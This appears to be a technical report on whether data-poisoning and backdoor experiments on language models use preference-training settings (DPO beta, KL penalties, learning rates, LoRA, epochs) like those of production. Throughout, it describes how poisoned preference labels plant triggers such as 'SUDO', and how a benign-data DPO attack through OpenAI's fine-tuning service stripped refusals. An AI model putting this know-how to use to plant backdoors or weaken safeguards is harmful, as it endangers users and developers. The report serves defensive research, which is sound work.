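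*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used much of OpenAI's range, training GPT-4.1 mini for three epochs at betas of 0.05, 0.2, 0.5 and 2. The paper reports the reciprocals of these values, so a larger number means stronger pressure from the preferences. Its loosest setting, a beta of 0.05, therefore appears as 20, which a reader could mistake for an extremely tight one.

OpenAI recommends that customers first run SFT on some of the preferred responses, then start DPO from that model. If the data is poisoned, this could train the starting model on the attacker's responses too. Together AI recommends the same order and also shows customers the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference, which is more informative than beta alone but still only an average.

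### How far open recipes can stand in for closed ones

The exact KL coefficients that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2022 come from PPO runs on models several generations old. They show that both companies once trained assistants with weak penalties, but not what either company does now. The documentation for OpenAI's fine-tuning service is more recent, but it covers customers' changes to a finished model and doesn't give the default beta.

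Open recipes are a better guide to the available methods than to the numbers a closed developer would choose. A KL coefficient is tuned for a particular reward scale, learning rate and way of counting tokens, so a developer who changes any of these has to tune it again. Closed developers may also get their preference data from different sources. The recipes in the first table that document large collections of human comparisons date from 2022 to 2024, and Ai2's newer recipes get their comparisons from other models. A company that still pays many people to compare responses, or learns from its users' ratings, would be open to attacks that Ai2's current recipes largely avoid, even if it used the same coefficient.

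## Do poisoning experiments use settings like those of production?

Poisoning experiments only partly match production settings. Most DPO experiments use a beta close to a common production value, but with higher learning rates and often more epochs, so they probably overstate how easily a backdoor would enter a production model. The bias in the best-known PPO experiment is harder to judge, because its run was short and its KL coefficient is unknown. None of the main experiments appears to report realised KL, which would show how far the policy moved.

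### Why two betas cannot be compared by size

As the earlier calculations showed, a PPO coefficient is hard to interpret without the reward scale. A DPO beta is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the loss sums or averages the log-ratio over tokens. If both responses in a pair are 200 tokens long, the summed log-ratio is 200 times the average, so a beta of 0.1 in the standard loss, which sums, equals a beta of 20 in an averaged one. At this length, Ai2's averaged beta of 5 is a quarter as strong as a standard beta of 0.1, although the number is 50 times as large. If the two responses differ in length, no single conversion is exact.

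PPO-style training also has to estimate the KL from responses sampled from the policy, and implementations use different formulas. Three common ones are log ρ, log ρ + 1/ρ − 1, and (log ρ)²/2, where ρ is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. Implementations apply them to each token, but this example applies them to a whole response for simplicity. If the policy gives the harmful answer to a triggered prompt 90% of the time and the reference model gives it 0.1% of the time, the first two estimates average 5.9 nats, which is the true KL, and the third averages 21. At a KL coefficient of 0.1, the average penalty is 0.59 reward units with either of the first two and 2.1 with the third.

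Even estimates with the same average can restrain the policy differently if the implementation adds them to the loss instead of subtracting them from the reward. On fresh samples, the gradient of log ρ averages to zero, so adding log ρ to the loss has no systematic effect at any coefficient. The gradient of log ρ + 1/ρ − 1 averages to the gradient of the KL in the opposite direction, from the reference to the policy, which is only 2.3 nats in this example.

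Beta also doesn't determine the learning rate or the number of updates. With an adaptive optimiser, each update moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate, so multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives a crude limit on how far each parameter can move. The five-epoch runs by Pathmanathan and colleagues had about 13,300 updates, for a limit of 0.19. The standard run by Hillel and colleagues had about 61 updates at a higher learning rate, for a limit of 0.006. Both used a beta of 0.1, but the longer runs could move their trained weights about 30 times as far. This calculation ignores changes in the learning rate during training, and weight movement is only a loose guide to KL.

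### What the experiments used

| Experiment | Method and β | Reference model | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rando and Tramèr | PPO, tuned but value not stated | SFT model trained on poisoned data | One epoch, two in one test |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO, 0.1 except in the beta sweep | Described as the pretrained model | Learning rate 1.41 × 10⁻⁵, LoRA rank 8, batches of 16, two to five epochs |
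| Fu and colleagues | DPO, not in the hyperparameter table | SFT model trained on clean data | Learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁴, LoRA rank 16, batches of 32, one epoch |
| Hillel and colleagues | KTO, 0.1 | Zephyr-7B-beta, a released chat model | Learning rate 10⁻⁴ for one epoch or 2 × 10⁻⁵ for three, LoRA rank 16, batches of 33 |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Best-of-32, no KL penalty | None | Three rounds of supervised training on the winning responses |

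Fu and colleagues compared 22 models, but their hyperparameter table leaves out DPO's beta. The only betas it lists are for the AdamW optimiser. They used TRL, Hugging Face's library for preference training, whose DPO trainer has a default beta of 0.1. That value is the best guess, but a reader would have to check their code to be sure.

Pathmanathan and colleagues describe their reference as the original pretrained model, although their pipeline runs SFT before DPO. They may mean the SFT model that DPO started from. If they mean the pretrained model literally, SFT had already moved the policy away from the reference before DPO began, so the margins did not start at zero.

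LoRA also multiplies the trained weights by a factor, usually a constant called alpha divided by the rank. This factor is 2 in Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiment and 1 in Fu and colleagues', so the same learning rate would produce different step sizes in the two.

Although these papers don't appear to report realised KL, a reader can calculate a minimum from the attack's success rate. Sort the responses into those that show the planted behaviour and those that don't. Merging responses into two groups can only lower the KL, so if training raises the behaviour's frequency from q to p, the KL is at least

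p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

Fu and colleagues' clean Llama-3-8B model mentioned Tesla in about 0.06% of its responses. The poisoned model mentioned it in about 97% with "SUDO" as the trigger, but in only about 6% with the original trigger. If the reference model mentioned Tesla as rarely as the clean model, the KL on triggered prompts was at least 7 nats with "SUDO" and at least 0.2 nats with the original trigger. The training settings were the same in both cases, so a reader can't infer from them how far a policy moved on triggered prompts.

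### Which way the differences push

The next table grades each judgement by its support. "Measured" means an experiment varied the setting, "derived" means the judgement follows from a calculation, and "guessed" means it has neither kind of direct support.

| Difference from production | Measured attack success is probably | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO beta of about 0.1 | About right for most recipes, too high for LLM-jp-4 | Derived |
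| Higher DPO learning rates | Too high | Derived |
| More DPO epochs | Too high | Measured, with exceptions |
| LoRA instead of training all weights | Too high | Measured on a different attack |
| Shorter PPO run | Too low | Measured in one test |
| Unknown PPO coefficient | Biased in an unknown direction | Guessed |
| Reference trained on poisoned data | Too high if production SFT data are clean | Derived |
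| Reference trained on clean data | Too low if poisoned labels affect production SFT data | Derived |
| Settings chosen to make the attack work | Too high | Guessed |
| Smaller datasets | Too low at a given poisoning rate | Guessed |

Beta is one of the smaller mismatches between experiments and production. Llama 3 also used 0.1, although Meta didn't disclose how it counted tokens. Responses in Anthropic's data average about 55 words by Fu and colleagues' count, or roughly 75 tokens. At that length, Ai2's averaged beta of 5 equals an ordinary beta of about 0.07. The equivalent beta is lower for longer responses, but by the earlier calculation, going below 0.1 makes little difference to a backdoor when the optimiser is adaptive. The exception is LLM-jp-4, which used a beta of 0.5, so experiments at 0.1 are a poor guide to it.

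The gap in learning rates is much larger. Pathmanathan and colleagues used a rate 1.4 times Llama 3's and 28 times Tulu 3 8B's. Fu and colleagues used one 30 times Llama 3's and 600 times Tulu 3 8B's. These ratios exaggerate the difference, because LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than training all the weights. But even divided by ten to allow for this, Fu and colleagues' rate is three times Llama 3's and 60 times Tulu 3 8B's. Such a run won't necessarily stay as close to the reference model as a production run with the same beta.

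Still, Fu and colleagues' high learning rate did not ruin their models. On 100 prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated the clean Llama-3-8B model's response more helpful than the dataset's preferred response 71% of the time. A run can therefore score well on an ordinary quality test while using a learning rate far above production values.

Production DPO recipes mostly use one epoch, while Pathmanathan and colleagues report results for two to five epochs. Their tests are the main evidence that longer training strengthens a backdoor in DPO, but the effect varies between models. Fu and colleagues trained Yi-1.5-9B, one of their most resistant models, for up to five epochs. The attacks generally became more effective, but the entity's frequency rose by less than 10 percentage points and sometimes fell between epochs.

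The three experiments with DPO or KTO in the table all used LoRA, whereas developers of production models often train all the weights. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRA with full training on Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's attack succeeded on 85% of responses after LoRA and 63% after full training. Two other attacks also succeeded more often with LoRA, at 64% compared with 24% and 10% compared with 4%. None of these attacks planted a trigger, so the size of the difference may not be the same for backdoors.

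Rando and Tramèr's PPO policy, however, wrote about 42,500 responses in one epoch, and the production PPO runs described earlier were all at least twice as long. At a 3% poisoning rate, their attack worked only after a second epoch, so a production-length run might have learned the backdoor from less poisoned data.

But their training may also have been less constrained than a developer would accept for a released model. In the samples they published, the unpoisoned models answered one harmful question with "Sorry, what?", and the models with 10% poisoning answered several untriggered prompts with only three dots. A developer who saw this might tighten the penalty, stop earlier or change the reward. The harmlessness score barely reflects the problem, because an empty answer is harmless. So although the shorter run would by itself make the attack look weaker, the net direction of the bias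 in this experiment is unclear.

Reference models vary among both experiments and production systems. In theory, Rando and Tramèr's poisoned SFT model made their attack easier than a clean one would have. Fu and colleagues used a clean SFT model, which could make an attack harder than it would be in Meta's pipeline, where a reward model trained on preference labels helps choose the next round's SFT data. Baumgärtner and colleagues' method resembles that part of Meta's pipeline. However, Meta collected new labels each round, which might dilute an attack that poisoned only the first round's labels.

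Hillel and colleagues use a reference model like the one a company would use when updating a finished chat model on its users' ratings. However, they adjusted the training to suit the attack. For open-ended tests, they lowered the learning rate and trained for three epochs, partly to keep the model from collapsing and partly to help it learn the false claims. A developer would tune for ordinary performance and might choose settings that suit the attack less well.

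Dataset size also makes it hard to apply experimental poisoning rates to production. Hillel and colleagues found that attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose false financial news in 73% of two-option tests, up from 34% without poison. If this also holds for backdoor triggers, an attacker would need to poison a smaller percentage of a larger production dataset. Rando and Tramèr's PPO results suggest the opposite, since the poisoning rate mattered more than the number of poisoned prompts the policy saw. The two studies differed in methods and goals, so the effect of scaling up the dataset is still uncertain.

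### The nearest test on production systems

Yoon and colleagues came closest to testing a production system, in a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to run DPO on a very small set of preference pairs with no harmful content. They tested the fine-tuned models on 300 harmful instructions, sampling five responses to each and using GPT-5-mini as the judge.

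The attack success rate was 59% for GPT-4o and 70% for GPT-4.1, while the original models had given harmful answers about 12% and 7% of the time. With the original models as the references, the formula above gives an average realised KL on these instructions of at least 0.6 nats for GPT-4o and 1.3 for GPT-4.1. The DPO loss didn't directly limit this change, because none of the training pairs contained a harmful request.

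Yoon and colleagues give a beta of 0.1 for DPO, but they state it after the settings for their open-weight models and don't say whether it also applied to the OpenAI runs. Even if it did, how strongly it held the model to the reference would depend on how the service counts tokens. They also trained on their small dataset many times over and raised the learning rate, so the constraint may have been weak at almost any plausible beta.

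The attack also gave the customer far more control than an annotator who poisons a minority of pairs has. The customer supplied the whole dataset, so no clean labels counteracted the change. In Rando and Tramèr's data, at least 90% of the pairs were clean, and many of them trained the model to refuse. A customer can also choose the learning rate and number of epochs, while a malicious annotator has to accept the developer's settings.

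The customer's model also became more willing to answer harmful requests in general, without needing a trigger, which a developer could detect with an ordinary safety test. A backdoor has to leave untriggered behaviour mostly unchanged, so the poisoned data must teach the model a distinction that this attack didn't require. The high success rates therefore show that OpenAI's fine-tuning process could weaken refusals in a production model, but they aren't a basis for estimating how often a minority of poisoned examples would plant a backdoor.

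The study reports performance on ordinary tasks as well as attack success. GPT-4o's score on a set of school-level maths problems rose from 86% to 92%, while its score for following instructions fell from 91% to 82%. GPT-4.1 stayed at about 80% on the maths problems and fell from 93% to 88% on instructions. A developer who checked only maths would have missed both the decline in instruction-following and the loss of refusals.

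### What future experiments should report

A paper on a poisoning experiment should report the KL coefficient and the details needed to interpret its size. For DPO, these include whether the loss sums or averages over tokens and the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. For PPO, they include the spread of the rewards after any rescaling, the KL formula, and whether the penalty is applied to the reward or the loss. For both methods, the paper should also report the learning-rate schedule, the number of updates and any LoRA scaling.

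Researchers should report the reference model's exact checkpoint, the data used to train it, whether those data included poison, and whether the reference changed during training. They can also test how often the reference already produces the planted behaviour on triggered prompts, which directly indicates how large the KL penalty would be for a complete backdoor.

Researchers should report realised KL separately for triggered and clean prompts, because a backdoor barely changes the overall average. They can measure it without further training by sampling responses from the finished policy, calculating each response's probability under the policy and the reference, and averaging the log-ratios. They should sample from the policy's full distribution, because always taking the most likely token would hide changes in less likely responses.

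Finally, researchers should save checkpoints throughout training at each beta and compare attack success between those with similar clean performance, meaning similar helpfulness on ordinary prompts and similar refusal rates on untriggered harmful requests. If a beta of 0.5 gives a weaker backdoor than 0.1 at the same clean performance, the higher penalty has limited the attack more than it has limited useful learning. If the backdoors are equally strong, the developer could have got the same protection by stopping the run at 0.1 earlier.
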